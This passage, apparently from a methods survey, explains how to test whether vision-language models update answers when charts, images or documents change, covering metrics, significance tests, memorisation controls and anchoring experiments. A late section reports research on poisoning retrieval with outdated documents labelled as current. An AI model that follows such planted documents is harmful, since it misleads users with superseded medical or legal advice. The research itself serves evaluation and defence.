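The size of the paraphrase also affects how many answers change. On one question, rewording 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers, while rewording 60% changed 14%. Yang and colleagues therefore matched each paraphrase to the edit under study by the amount of text changed. The paraphrases may sometimes have altered the meaning slightly, which would make the comparison too strict.

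This criticism applies less to a test in which the correct answer changes, because only one new answer is right. Swapping a patient's gender shouldn't affect most diagnoses, so any new answer is suspect and the only evidence is the number of new answers. Raising East's sales above North's, however, should change the answer from "North" to "East". A model that changed its answer at random would be as likely to say "South" or "West" as "East".

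Yang and colleagues included a case of this kind to check that their method could detect a real effect. They swapped the gender terms and asked whether the patient was male. Two Llama models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases. These rates were 84 and 96 points higher than with paraphrases, a difference too large to be caused by general instability.

Knowing how the answer should change helps rule out chance as an explanation for correct updates, but not for errors. When a model answers the original chart correctly and then answers "South" for the altered one, it may have failed on the new data, or it may give a different answer to almost any altered chart. The reconstruction, like a paraphrase, leaves the data unchanged, so a closer match would be a variant that changes the data by a similar amount without changing the gold answer. In the shop chart, cutting South from 30 to 10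 would change one bar by the same amount as raising East from 40 to 60, but the answer would still be "North". If the model fails both versions equally often, its errors probably have little to do with updating.

Such a baseline must come from questions of similar difficulty. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six datasets in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, presenting each question in 24 ways that should not affect the answer. A model's accuracy on a dataset explained 92.4% of the variation in how consistently it answered. This fits the reconstruction figures, in which the benchmark with the lowest original accuracy also had the most failures on unchanged data. A stable result on ChartQA therefore can't be used as a baseline for ChartMuseum.

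Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also compared consistency with a chance baseline, but their baseline assumes that a model is equally likely to answer every question correctly. On film reviews, where the models were 95% to 97% accurate, the baseline predicted consistent answers on 33% to 54% of questions, and the models were actually consistent on 81% to 94%. Much of that difference could arise because some questions are easier than others. The formula for expected CVA includes this variation, which makes it a harder baseline to beat.

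Evaluators can also compare all of a model's answers instead of counting the ones that changed. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) measures the distance between the answers to an altered prompt and a null distribution, and reports a p-value. This can reveal a shift before the most common answer changes, but it doesn't show whether the model updated correctly.

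### Error bars and significance tests

GPT-5.4's CVA on ChartMuseum is based on 100 families with ten variants each. The variants in a family have so much in common that the 1,000 answers aren't independent. If they were, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 points either way. If all ten variants in a family always turned out the same way, the test would contain only 100 separate results and the margin would be about 9 points, so the true margin is somewhere between 3 and 9 points.

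A bootstrap that resamples whole families can estimate it:

1. Draw 142 families at random from the 142 in the benchmark, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep each family's original, reconstruction and variants together.
3. Work out CVA from this new set, again counting only families with a correct original.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

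Resampling individual variants would count ten related answers as ten separate pieces of evidence, making the range too narrow. Kelly and colleagues therefore resampled families. For some chart benchmarks, even the family is too small a unit because different questions can share a chart. The 142 ChartMuseum questions come from 98 charts, and the 150 ChartQA questions from 75, so resampling charts and keeping all the questions about each chart together is safer.

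The bootstrap measures how much the result might change with different charts, which Wang calls data noise. Prediction noise is the variation in a model's answers to the same question. In the 100-question example, the total variance of a single answer is 0.24, of which 0.09 is data noise and 0.15 is prediction noise. When nothing fails to generalise, prediction noise lowers CVA by exactly the prediction noise divided by OA, which here is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25.

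Running the model more often reduces only the prediction noise. With 142 such questions, the standard error of OA would be 4.1 points after one run and 3.1 after averaging three. No number of runs would bring it below 2.5, because that part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. GPT-5.4's VA had a standard deviation of 0.006 over three runs, but all three used the same charts, so this figure is not a margin of error for new charts.

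Lowering the temperature doesn't avoid this problem. On one coding benchmark, Wang found that the total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, but prediction noise was the larger part at 0.8 and data noise was the larger part at 0.2.

Comparing results question by question helps much more. On a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two models scored separately had to differ by about 12 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing their results on each problem and averaging several runs reduced this to between 2 and 4 points. A chart test can likewise pair each original with its variants, although Wang's calculations don't account for the clustering introduced by having several variants per original.

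Jiang and colleagues compared OA with VA using a paired sign-flip permutation test. For each family, this kind of test takes the difference between the model's accuracy on the variants and its result on the original. If changing the data had no effect, a difference of a given size would be equally likely in either direction. The test therefore randomly keeps or reverses the sign of each family's difference, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. Each family counts once, so extra variants don't make the evidence look stronger than it is.

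On ChartMuseum, the drop was significant for seven of the nine proprietary models and none of the six open ones. The open models had less accuracy to lose, so this doesn't show that they were more robust. Five of the 15 models dropped significantly on ChartQA, and no model changed significantly on CharXiv. Across all 45 tests, 12 results were significant at the 5% level, compared with about two expected by chance.

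This is the study's firmest statistical result, because OA and VA involve no selection. It shows that several models do worse on ChartMuseum variants than on the originals, but not whether the cause is failed generalisation or harder charts. The study reports no such test for CVA. The useful test would be whether CVA is below repeat accuracy. Testing whether it is below 1 would be pointless, since chance alone ensures that it is.

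### A minimum design

A study that wants to report failed generalisation, and not just a low CVA, needs at least the following:

- Run every original once, and use that run only to select families.
- Run the original, the reconstruction and at least three variants three more times each, at the temperature people will actually use. Among the variants, include one that changes the data by a similar amount but keeps the gold answer.
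- Report repeat accuracy on the original, accuracy on the reconstruction, and CVA side by side, all from the fresh runs.
- Report OA and VA over all families as well, to show whether the variants are harder overall.
- Count a failed generalisation only when the original and the reconstruction are right every time and the same variant is wrong every time.
- Work out how many variants would meet that criterion by chance. If errors were random at a rate of 20%, about 8 in every 1,000 variants would be wrong three times running.
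- Before presenting a single chart as an example, run it at least five more times. A variant on which the model has an even chance will fail all five only 3% of the time.
- Resample whole charts to get a margin of error for the difference between repeat accuracy and CVA.

With three variants, this takes 16 answers per family. Running an original, a reconstruction and ten variants once each takes 12. When the budget is fixed, it is better to cut some variants than to cut repeats.

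## Finding out why a model repeated its old answer or changed to a wrong one

When a model reads a chart correctly and then fails on a variant, it usually moves to a new wrong answer instead of repeating the old one. Jiang and colleagues found more noisy updates than stale predictions for all 15 models on all three benchmarks. These are the averages for each group of models, with a last column, calculated from the other figures, for the share of errors that were stale:

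| Benchmark | Models | CU | NU | SP | Stale share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Proprietary | 0.929 | 0.066 | 0.005 | 7% |
| ChartQA | Open | 0.851 | 0.125 | 0.023 | 16% |
| CharXiv | Proprietary | 0.726 | 0.214 | 0.060 | 22% |
| CharXiv | Open | 0.473 | 0.378 | 0.149 | 28% |
| ChartMuseum | Proprietary | 0.579 | 0.327 | 0.094 | 22% |
| ChartMuseum | Open | 0.410 | 0.432 | 0.158 | 27% |

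Models differ a lot within these groups. On ChartMuseum, stale predictions made up 15% of GPT-4.1 mini's errors and 41% of LLaVA-OneVision's.

ChartMuseum also labels each question by where its answer comes from, and CVA depends heavily on this:

| Source of the answer | CVA, proprietary | CVA, open |
|---|---|---|
| Text printed on the chart | 0.787 | 0.482 |
| Either text or visual marks | 0.620 | 0.464 |
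| Text and marks combined | 0.532 | 0.413 |
| Visual marks only | 0.460 | 0.331 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro got 95% of the variants right when the answer was in printed text, but only 47% when it had to judge lengths, positions or shapes. In one of the text families, the chart prints each party's number of seats. Jiang and colleagues show some models' answers for this family, and all of them changed correctly from 47 to 72. Visual questions are probably harder to begin with, so some of the gap between 95% and 47% would appear even if new data caused no errors. Still, misreading the marks is an obvious possible cause of the wrong answers.

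### Do models repeat themselves more than coincidence would predict?

Each model received the original chart and the variant in separate requests, so a model that answered "North" to both had no access to its first answer when it gave the second. Some models will have repeated an answer by coincidence.

Suppose a question has *K* equally likely answers and the correct one has changed. A wrong answer must be one of the other *K* − 1, and one of those is the old answer. By chance alone, 1/(*K* − 1) of the errors will match the old answer. That is a third with four shops, a quarter with five and a fifth with six.

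On ChartMuseum, 22% of the proprietary models' errors were stale. Five or six plausible answers per question would be enough to produce that figure without memory. Many chart questions have about that many plausible answers, so the overall SP rate is weak evidence that models keep old answers.

However, the baseline is rough. Some variants have the same correct answer as the original, so an error on one of them can't be stale. If a fifth of the errors came from such variants, the stale share of the rest would be 28%, which is harder to explain by chance. The options are also rarely equally likely. For example, a chart may have twelve bars but only three that anyone could mistake for the tallest.

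Numerical answers need separate treatment because, after the data change, a model is much more likely to repeat "4" by coincidence than "1,347". In one CharXiv question, the model has to count the steps between two points on a staircase-shaped line. The correct answer is 4 in the original and 6 in the variant. On the variant, GPT-5.4 answered 10, GPT-5.4 mini answered 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 4. Only Gemini's answer counts as stale, because it matches the original answer, but Gemini may have miscounted just as the other two did.

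The other variants in the family could provide a better baseline, though this is a proposal, not an established method. Suppose the correct answer is "North" in the original shop chart, "East" in one variant and "South" in another. When a model gets the "East" variant wrong, an evaluator could check whether it answered "North" or "South". Each is the correct answer for another chart in the family, so a model with no bias toward the original answer should give them about equally often.

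If 22% of a model's errors match its answer to the original and 20% match the correct answer to an average sibling, the repeated answers need almost no further explanation, but if the second figure is 8%, most of them need another cause. The comparison should exclude siblings that have the same correct answer as the original or the current variant. It needs no new model runs, because the answers are already on file.

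Even if a model repeated the original answer more often than expected, that would not prove it had memorised the answer. The original chart usually shows real data and the variants show invented data, so the model may be drawing on general knowledge when it repeats the original answer.

### Rival causes and how to tell them apart

Once coincidence is ruled out, each kind of error still has several possible causes, which predict different things:

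| Error | Possible cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | Memory of the test question | Repeats become rare on originals the model cannot have seen |
| Stale | A change too small to see | Repeats become rarer as the change gets larger, and people miss the small changes too |
| Stale | Reliance on what is typical | Repeats also occur on newly made items, but not on invented subjects with no typical answer |
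| Noisy | Misreading the evidence | The model answers correctly when it gets the same data as a table |
| Noisy | A harder variant | People and other models also do worse on it, and a variant without the extra difficulty causes no trouble |
| Noisy | A calculation slip | The written working has the right figures and the wrong arithmetic |
| Noisy | Instability | The answer differs between repeat runs, or the model fails as often when the data have not changed |

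The metals-price chart with the unlabelled month is a harder variant. Repeat runs, which identify instability, should come before the other checks.

### What the models' explanations can and cannot show

Jiang and colleagues looked for signs of memory in the short explanations that came with the answers. They took every stale prediction by three models on ChartMuseum (91 from GPT-5.4, 65 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 96 from Gemini 2.5 Pro) and an equal number of each model's noisy updates. GPT-4.1 mini compared each explanation with the one the same model had given for the original chart, and scored from 0 to 100 how much the new explanation reused factual claims about that chart. It was not told which errors were stale.

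| Model | Claims reused, stale predictions | Claims reused, noisy updates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.1 | 59.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.8 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6 | 65.7 |

The gap is large for all three models, but part of it is unavoidable because a stale explanation supports the same answer as before. A model that answers "North" twice will probably give the same explanation both times, that North has the tallest bar, while a model that switches to "South" has to give a different one. The judge did not receive the answers separately, but the explanations reveal them.

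A model could also make the same claims twice because it misread the new chart. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot tell memorisation from chance, misreading or a harder variant.

A fairer comparison would use variants where "North" is still the correct answer and the model gave it, since there the model argues for "North" from the new data. If stale explanations reuse more of the original claims than those explanations do, the shared answer can't fully explain the reuse. The strongest evidence would be repeated details that were true only of the original, such as "North sold 50" when the new chart shows 45.

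The "Time Wasters" chart is an example of how hard it is to interpret a single case. It shows activities as coloured bands along an age axis, with the "Time Wasters" category in red, and the question is which activity in that category lasts longest. The correct answer is "Watching TV" in the original chart and a different activity in the variant, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all answered "Watching TV" again for the variant. GPT-5.4 gave almost the same explanation both times, including the comparison with video games and concerts.

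That looks like recitation, but the other two explanations changed. Claude put the start of television watching at age 1–2 in the original and 3–4 in the variant, where it also listed concerts as a third red activity. Gemini moved the start from about age 6 to about 4 and added video games. Both models seem to have used some information from the new image, though they may have misread it.

Claude and Gemini also gave different explanations for the original chart. Claude named television and video games as the red activities, and Gemini named television and concerts. They reached the same correct answer from different readings, so that answer is poor evidence that either model read the chart properly.

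All three causes of stale predictions in the table could explain this case. The chart comes from a published benchmark, so the models may have memorised it. The bands have irregular shapes and no marked endpoints, and the variant looks much like the original, so the change is easy to miss. Television is also a plausible guess for the longest-running time waster, even without seeing the chart.

Three more variants would help separate these explanations: one that swaps the labels on the television and concert bands, one that makes the new longest band unmistakably longer, and one that replaces the activities with invented names. Jiang and colleagues picked this family because its SP rate was high, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

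### Old conditions carried into new problems

Mathematics is better for detecting repeated answers. A competition answer can be almost any number, so a wrong answer should match the old one by chance less often. Huang and colleagues counted how many of each model's errors on their edited problems matched the correct answer to the original problem.

o1-mini repeated its old answer in 9 of 60 errors (15%) on the hard edits, which the original method no longer solves, and in none of 14 on the simple ones. This difference could be due to chance, since 14 errors would include no repeats about one time in ten even if the true rate were 15% for both. For all 18 models combined, old answers made up 6.5% of errors on the hard edits and 4.5% on the simple ones.

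Huang and colleagues also checked whether the models were repeating old solutions. One response, from the small model Gemma-2-9B, was identical to the model's response to the original problem. The other responses were worded differently, but the models had ignored or misunderstood the condition that had changed.

In the problem about ten people at a round table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the ordered presentations as an ordinary group of three neighbours, which led it back to the original answer of 1/12. It failed in 10 of 20 runs, and about three of those failures had this cause. A convincing example of a model repeating its old answer may therefore represent only a minority of its errors on the same problem.

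The old problem can also influence an answer without making it stale. In one case, the original problem asks for all integers *n* that satisfy an equation, and the only one is 5. The edited problem changes the equation and asks for the smallest such integer, which is 10. In five of 20 runs, o1-mini answered "10 and 13", as if the problem still asked for all of them. This mistake is formally a noisy update because the answer isn't 5.

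Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each of two models and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorisation in this broader sense, where a model carries over a method or an assumption. These numbers are small, and a reader who knows the original problem may be too quick to see its influence. A model could also skip the word "smallest" because of careless reading rather than memorisation.

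Another test measured the effect of seeing the original problem and its solution by including both in the prompt. On the hard edits, this corrected 24 of o1-mini's wrong answers and made 24 right ones wrong. Some of these changes would have happened on any second run. It would help to count how many of the newly wrong answers matched the original problem's answer, since seeing the original should produce more of these matches than random variation would.

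Repeated answers were even rarer in a test that used picture-based maths questions. Zou and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same answer regardless of the changed conditions in about seven (4.1%) of the 171 questions it got wrong. In their main example, the model kept answering that the period of a sine wave was 2π when the graph showed a period of π or 4π.

A model that had never seen the test question could also make this mistake, because textbooks give 2π as the period of the standard sine function, but Zou and colleagues call it memorisation. In their wider analysis of Claude's errors, 33.1% came from misreading the figure, 26.6% from faulty reasoning and 17.8% from information the model had made up. Working on how Claude reads figures would improve it more than looking for leaked questions.

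### Published and unpublished originals

A model can't have memorised a test question it has never seen, so if memory of the test causes an effect, the effect should disappear when researchers build variants from unpublished original questions.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, compared models' accuracy on MMLU, a public multiple-choice benchmark, and on a set of Spanish university-entrance questions that had never been public. In each question, they replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% on the public questions and 50% on the private ones.

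Most of the drop therefore remained when the models could not have seen the originals. The most likely reason is that the new format is harder, because a model has to reject every other option. The remaining seven points could come from some memorisation, or from the differences in subject and level between the two exams.

*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024), a survey, explains that such tests assume the altered questions are otherwise similar to the originals. A fall in accuracy suggests memorization only if that is true. The two sets here clearly differ in other ways, so the private exam is a very useful control.

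The results of Huang and colleagues include a cleaner example. They drew their problems from both the training and test sets of the MATH benchmark, and developers are much more likely to have trained on the training set.

| Model | Source of the problems | Originals | Simple edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | Training part | 32% | 7% |
| MetaMath-13B | Test part | 5% | 8% |
| o1-mini | Training part | 94% | 93% |
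| o1-mini | Test part | 95% | 97% |

MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, did far better on original questions from the training part, but a simple edit removed that advantage entirely. This is about as clear a sign of memorised questions as accuracy figures can give. The o1-mini results show no such pattern. A chart benchmark could make the same comparison with SP rates by taking some originals from published sources and making others from scratch.

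### When the typical answer is wrong

A model can't have memorized original questions that were never published, but it can still answer them from general knowledge. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of general knowledge by generating 554 new pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair is normal, and the other has an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models had to count that part.

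Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. On the altered pictures, 39.1% of answers gave the usual number and 11.4% gave some other wrong number, so the usual number made up 77% of the errors. Each question had four options, so if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random, the usual number would have made up about 33% of the errors. When the models answered without options, it still made up about 74% of the errors, although far more wrong numbers were available.

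This is much stronger evidence than the chart results that models repeat old answers more often than coincidence would explain. The pictures were new, so leaked test questions can't explain it. People chose the right number for 97.5% of the altered pictures after seeing each for a few seconds, so the changes were visible. The problem also affects fairly recent models. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal pictures (96.9%) but only 47.5% on the altered ones. Most of these tests were run with reasoning off, but turning it on for four models raised accuracy on the altered pictures by only 3.8 points.

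Alzahrani and colleagues then tried to find out what triggers the typical answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the name was not the cause. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted cut the share of typical answers by 4.8 percentage points, so recognising the animal seems to contribute. The effect may have been small because a visible leg or feather is still enough to identify the animal.

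Whether parts were removed or added mattered more. Models gave the usual number for about two-thirds of the pictures with a part removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with parts added. A chart test could miss this difference if its variants only added bars or made them taller.

Small models can repeat their old answers almost every time. Zhou and colleagues found that a Qwen model with about 3 billion parameters answered correctly for 138 normal pictures and repeated its answer for 131 of the altered versions. Replacing the question with a direct instruction to count the legs barely helped, and the model still repeated its answer in 120 of 132 cases.

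None of this shows whether a model missed the change or detected it and gave the usual answer anyway, but a second question can help. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) pairs recoloured pictures, such as a blue strawberry, with questions about either the object's colour "here" or its "usual" colour. A model that answers "blue" to the first and "red" to the second has information about both colours and can distinguish between them.

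The same idea works for charts. After a model wrongly repeats "North", a tester can ask it how much East sold. If it answers 60, it can read the new bar but did not use it in the comparison. If it answers 40, the old value, memory becomes a more likely explanation. Any other number suggests that it misread the chart.

The follow-up question should not suggest an answer. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models with questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" All five were always right about the normal pictures but averaged 25% accuracy on the altered ones. The question mentions the usual number, which may have encouraged some of the wrong answers.

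### Making the change larger by degrees

If a model repeats its answer because the change is too small to see, a larger change should lead it to change its answer. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* with 27 classic optical illusions. In one, two equal circles look different in size because of the circles around them. Sun and colleagues altered the pictures by ten different amounts so that the familiar answer became wrong. They also made control versions without the parts that create the illusion, and measured how large a change had to be before people reliably noticed it.

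GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the original illusions and 4.5% on the altered ones, a fall of 87 points. On the controls, its score fell 44 points, from 96.6% to 52.2%. About half of the fall therefore occurred without a famous illusion to remember, but researchers would have attributed all of it to memory if they had not run the controls.

On altered illusions, GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 0% and 5% regardless of the size of the change, while Claude Opus 4.1's rose from 22% to 40% as the change grew. Sun and colleagues conclude that memory overrides vision completely in GPT-5 and competes with it in Claude. The Qwen models' accuracy fell less on the illusions than on the controls, which the researchers attribute to weak vision.

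These curves are hard to interpret because GPT-5's accuracy on the controls fell from 70% to 25% as the change grew, although a larger change should be easier to see. Until someone explains this drop, the comparison between illusions and controls is more convincing than the shape of either curve.

Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the shapes carefully. On illusions of size, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 points on the altered pictures and fell by 84 points on the originals. Sun and colleagues take the rise as proof that GPT-5 could see the changes all along, but a model that switched from always answering "same" to always answering "different" would produce much the same pattern. Testing the instruction on plain pairs of equal shapes would show which explanation is right.

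For charts, a graded test is easy to run once the drawing code exists. East's sales could rise to 51, 55, 60, 80 and 100 while North stays at 50. If the model repeats its old answer at 51 but not from 55 upward, that suggests it had trouble seeing the small difference. There must be another explanation if it still repeats the answer at 100.

### Taking the evidence away

Another approach is to ask the question without the chart, picture or document. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *LASTINGBENCH* with questions about long documents. Without the documents, GPT-4o still answered 41% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and Claude 3 Haiku answered 37%. The models had evidently learned many of the answers in training, though they may have learned the facts rather than the test questions.

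In a second test, Fang and colleagues kept the documents and rewrote each question so that it contradicted the original. For example, a question about which of two films came out first might become one about which came out last. The models could also reply "I don't know". This table compares the two tests on HotpotQA:

| Model | Correct without documents | Original answer to the contradictory question |
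|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27% | 37% |
| Phi-4 | 27% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39% | 13% |

Fang and colleagues attribute the repeated answers to memory, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which knew the most without the documents, repeated themselves the least. If memory were the main cause, they should have repeated themselves the most. The documents also still contain the original answer, so a model that misreads the new question can find it there without remembering it. GPT-4o wrote the contradictory questions, so the old answer may still be right for some of them.

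A more basic weakness of removing the evidence is that a model that can answer without the chart may still use the chart when it has one. Researchers can test this more directly if they have access to the model's internal workings. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) let a model process a picture and then blocked its access to the picture while it was writing its answer.

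When Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave only a final answer to a counting question, blocking its access to the picture did no measurable harm as long as the model could use the picture while processing the question. When it reasoned step by step, blocking the picture early lowered its accuracy. Blocking the picture at the wrong moment could therefore make it seem that the model never needed the picture.

Osaka and colleagues also replaced the model's stored information about one picture with information from another. When they did this before the model had written down the details it needed, its answers moved towards the count in the second picture. The swap had less effect after that point, because the model could rely on its own text.

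A similar swap could test why a model made a stale prediction. When the model wrongly repeats "North" for a variant, researchers could, early in its answer, replace the stored information with that from a chart in which West is far ahead. If the answer changes to "West", the model was using the picture and had probably misread the variant. If the answer stays at "North", it becomes more likely that the model relied on memory, a general expectation or a shortcut in the question, although its answer may also have been determined before the swap.

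## Measuring updates from images, documents, news and user feedback

The chart tests are fairly easy to interpret for two reasons. The model receives each chart in a separate request that doesn't include its earlier answers. The chart is also always right, so the model's answer should match it.

Suppose instead that a model has just explained why North sold most, and the user uploads a corrected chart in the same conversation. If the model repeats "North", it may have misread the new chart, or it may have relied on its earlier explanation. If the user uploads nothing and just says, "I think it was South", the model should keep its answer, and a measure that gives credit for any change would count a mistake as correct.

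Before choosing a measure, an evaluator therefore has to settle whether the model can see its earlier answer and whether the new evidence is credible.

### A new medical image in a separate request

The test most like the chart tests comes from medicine. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) took 40 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, which shows a medical image and offers five possible answers. They replaced each image with one that matched a wrong answer, making that answer correct, and left the text unchanged. In one question, they replaced a picture of dermatomyositis (a disease of the muscles and skin) with one of endocarditis (an infection of the heart's lining).

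The researchers searched Google for new images of the same kind and the same body part, then checked by hand that each one showed the right disease.

| Model | Accuracy with original images | Accuracy with replaced images | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% | −31.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% | −33.3 |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% | −24.2 |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% | −34.2 |
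| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% | +5.0 |

GPT-4o got only 37% of the originals right, when guessing would give 20%, so its accuracy had little room to fall and its result is not a sign of robustness.

Gu and colleagues conclude that the other models had learned to associate particular images with answers rather than interpret them. This is plausible because the Image Challenge is public. The models also did surprisingly well without any image. GPT-5 got 37.7% right on 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer from the text.

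But the new images may be harder to diagnose, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. A different picture of the original disease would be a useful control, like the reconstruction in the chart tests. If GPT-5 also failed on an unfamiliar picture of dermatomyositis, the change in the correct answer would not explain the failure.

These figures are OA and VA, so they don't show how often a model failed after getting the original right, but they do limit the possible range. GPT-5's CVA could be anywhere from 42%, if it got every replacement right in the families where it had missed the original, to 62%, if it got none of those right.

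Gu and colleagues also don't separate stale predictions from noisy updates, but they print all five models' answers to three of the questions, with three replacement images each. In 42 of these cases, the model had answered correctly with the original image. Applying the chart labels to those cases gives 18 correct updates, 10 stale predictions and 14 noisy updates. Each question has five options, so if the models chose among the four wrong ones at random, about 6 of the 24 errors would repeat the old answer. The actual count of 10 is higher, but three questions picked as illustrations aren't enough to show whether the models tend to repeat their old answers.

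In one replacement, a picture of a cerebral aneurysm took the place of one of a brain malformation, and all five models answered "Paget disease", which affects the bones. Since five models independently made the same new mistake, the image may be ambiguous or mislabelled, and a specialist should look at it before anyone attributes the mistake to the models.

### When the model can see its earlier reasoning

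Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested what happens when the picture changes while a model is still writing its reply. Their method, VisualSwap, works as follows:

1. The model receives a picture and a question, and writes out its reasoning and answer.
2. The testers add a sentence to the end of the reply, such as "Wait, let me check the figure again", as if the model had written it.
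3. They replace the picture with a similar one that has a different correct answer, and let the model continue.

The software then reprocesses everything from the start with the new picture. The old picture is gone, and only the model's description of it remains.

Shi and colleagues made 800 pairs of pictures from four existing benchmarks and tested 15 open models. The table shows two of these models, each in an "Instruct" version, which answers fairly directly, and a "Thinking" version, which reasons at length first. For the last column, the researchers ended the model's reply and added a user message asking the model to check the image again.

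| Model | New picture only | Picture swapped during the reply | Picture swapped, then the user asks for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The largest Thinking model fell from 88.8% to 34.1%, although it could read the new pictures well without its earlier reasoning present. In a fresh request, a repeated answer suggests that the model misread the evidence, relied on a memory or followed a general expectation. Here, another possible explanation is that the model was anchored to its own text. A language model chooses its next words based on everything in its context, including what it has already written. If its reasoning states that an angle is 60°, it can continue consistently from that statement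 without using the new picture, which shows 50°.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When Shi and colleagues kept only the first quarter of the reasoning, the large Thinking model averaged 67.5%, so its accuracy fell as more of its own text was available to it. When they doubled the weight the smaller Thinking model's internal calculations gave to the picture, its accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8%.

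They also split the large Thinking model's results by whether its first answer was right. Of the 675 questions it got right with the first picture, it got 447 wrong after the swap, so its CVA on these questions was 34%. Of the 125 it first got wrong, it got 45 right after the swap, repeated its old mistake on 72, and made a new mistake on 8.

Those 72 repeats are weaker evidence of anchoring than they look. The two pictures in a pair are very similar, so the same feature could mislead the model twice. It would help to know how often the model made the same mistake when it saw only the second picture.

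The way new evidence arrives makes a large difference to accuracy. An actual request from the user raised accuracy to 85.4%, close to its original level. Adding the markers for an empty user message raised it only to 37.9%, and a strongly worded warning inside the model's own reply raised it to 47.8%.

VisualSwap shows what a model relies on, but it doesn't measure how often users will meet the problem, because pictures don't normally change halfway through a reply. The results also don't cover the leading closed models, because their providers don't let outsiders insert text into a reply. On Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Shi and colleagues could only try the version with a user request. The model scored 86.1%, compared with 88.5% when given the new pictures alone.

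A tester can easily apply this design to charts by giving the model the variant once in a new conversation and once after its reply about the original. If the model reliably answers "East" in the first case and "North" in the second, the earlier reply caused the difference.

### When the new evidence is out of date

In the tests so far, the model should answer according to the evidence it is given. Likewise, when Longpre and colleagues replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage, they counted "Taiwan" as the answer the evidence supported. But someone who asks a factual question usually wants the true answer, and a search system may give the model an outdated document.

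*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 questions whose correct answers have changed, covering medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. For example, American courts deferred to federal agencies' interpretations of the law under a doctrine called *Chevron* until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. Older documents that correctly described *Chevron* as current law are now out of date.

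Here "stale" describes the document, not the model's answer, and the model's first answer is the one it should keep.

Ahmed and colleagues first asked each question without a document. They then asked it again with an outdated one, and calculated:

Poisoning rate = correct answers that become wrong with the outdated document / all answers that were correct without it

As with CVA, this measure includes only questions the model first answered correctly, but here any change is an error. GPT-5.5 changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%). The rate was much lower for law (12 of 46, or 26%), software (2 of 18) and platform rules (2 of 15).

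The medical figure depends on what the model was told to do. In the strongest version of their prompt, Ahmed and colleagues labelled the outdated document "Most current retrieved documentation" and instructed the model to follow it if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. A model that obeys has followed a user who misinformed it, which is different from failing to judge a document for itself. The appendix with the GPT-5.5 results doesn't specify which prompt that model received.

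When an outdated document carried only a plain label giving its year, two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, lost 30% and 37% of their correct medical answers, respectively. Adding the instruction to follow the document raised these rates to 66% and 75%. Outdated documents therefore misled both models even without the instruction, but the instruction accounted for about half of the higher rates.

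Ahmed and colleagues also gave six models up-to-date documents for the 87 medical questions. Each model then gave the current answer to at least 86 of them, and no correct answer became wrong, so random slips can't explain the poisoning. The result also shows that these models would seem excellent at updating in a test that used only trustworthy evidence, even though some of them would have followed almost any document.

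In a further test, they kept the document the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. For 50 of the questions, the model saw the same old document twice, once with a date when its advice still applied and once with a later date. The score is the difference between two rates:

Applicability gap = rate of old answers while the document applies − rate of old answers after it stops applying

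A gap of 1 is perfect, and a gap of 0 means the date made no difference. With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.12 and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.14. When the prompt stated when the document stopped applying, they scored 1.00 and 0.94. Two smaller models improved much less, to 0.18 and 0.30.

The improvement is useful to anyone building a search system, because adding an expiry date to each document could prevent many mistakes. But the two versions test different abilities. The model only has to compare two dates when the prompt includes the expiry date, but otherwise it has to know that the advice changed and when, which it may never have learned.

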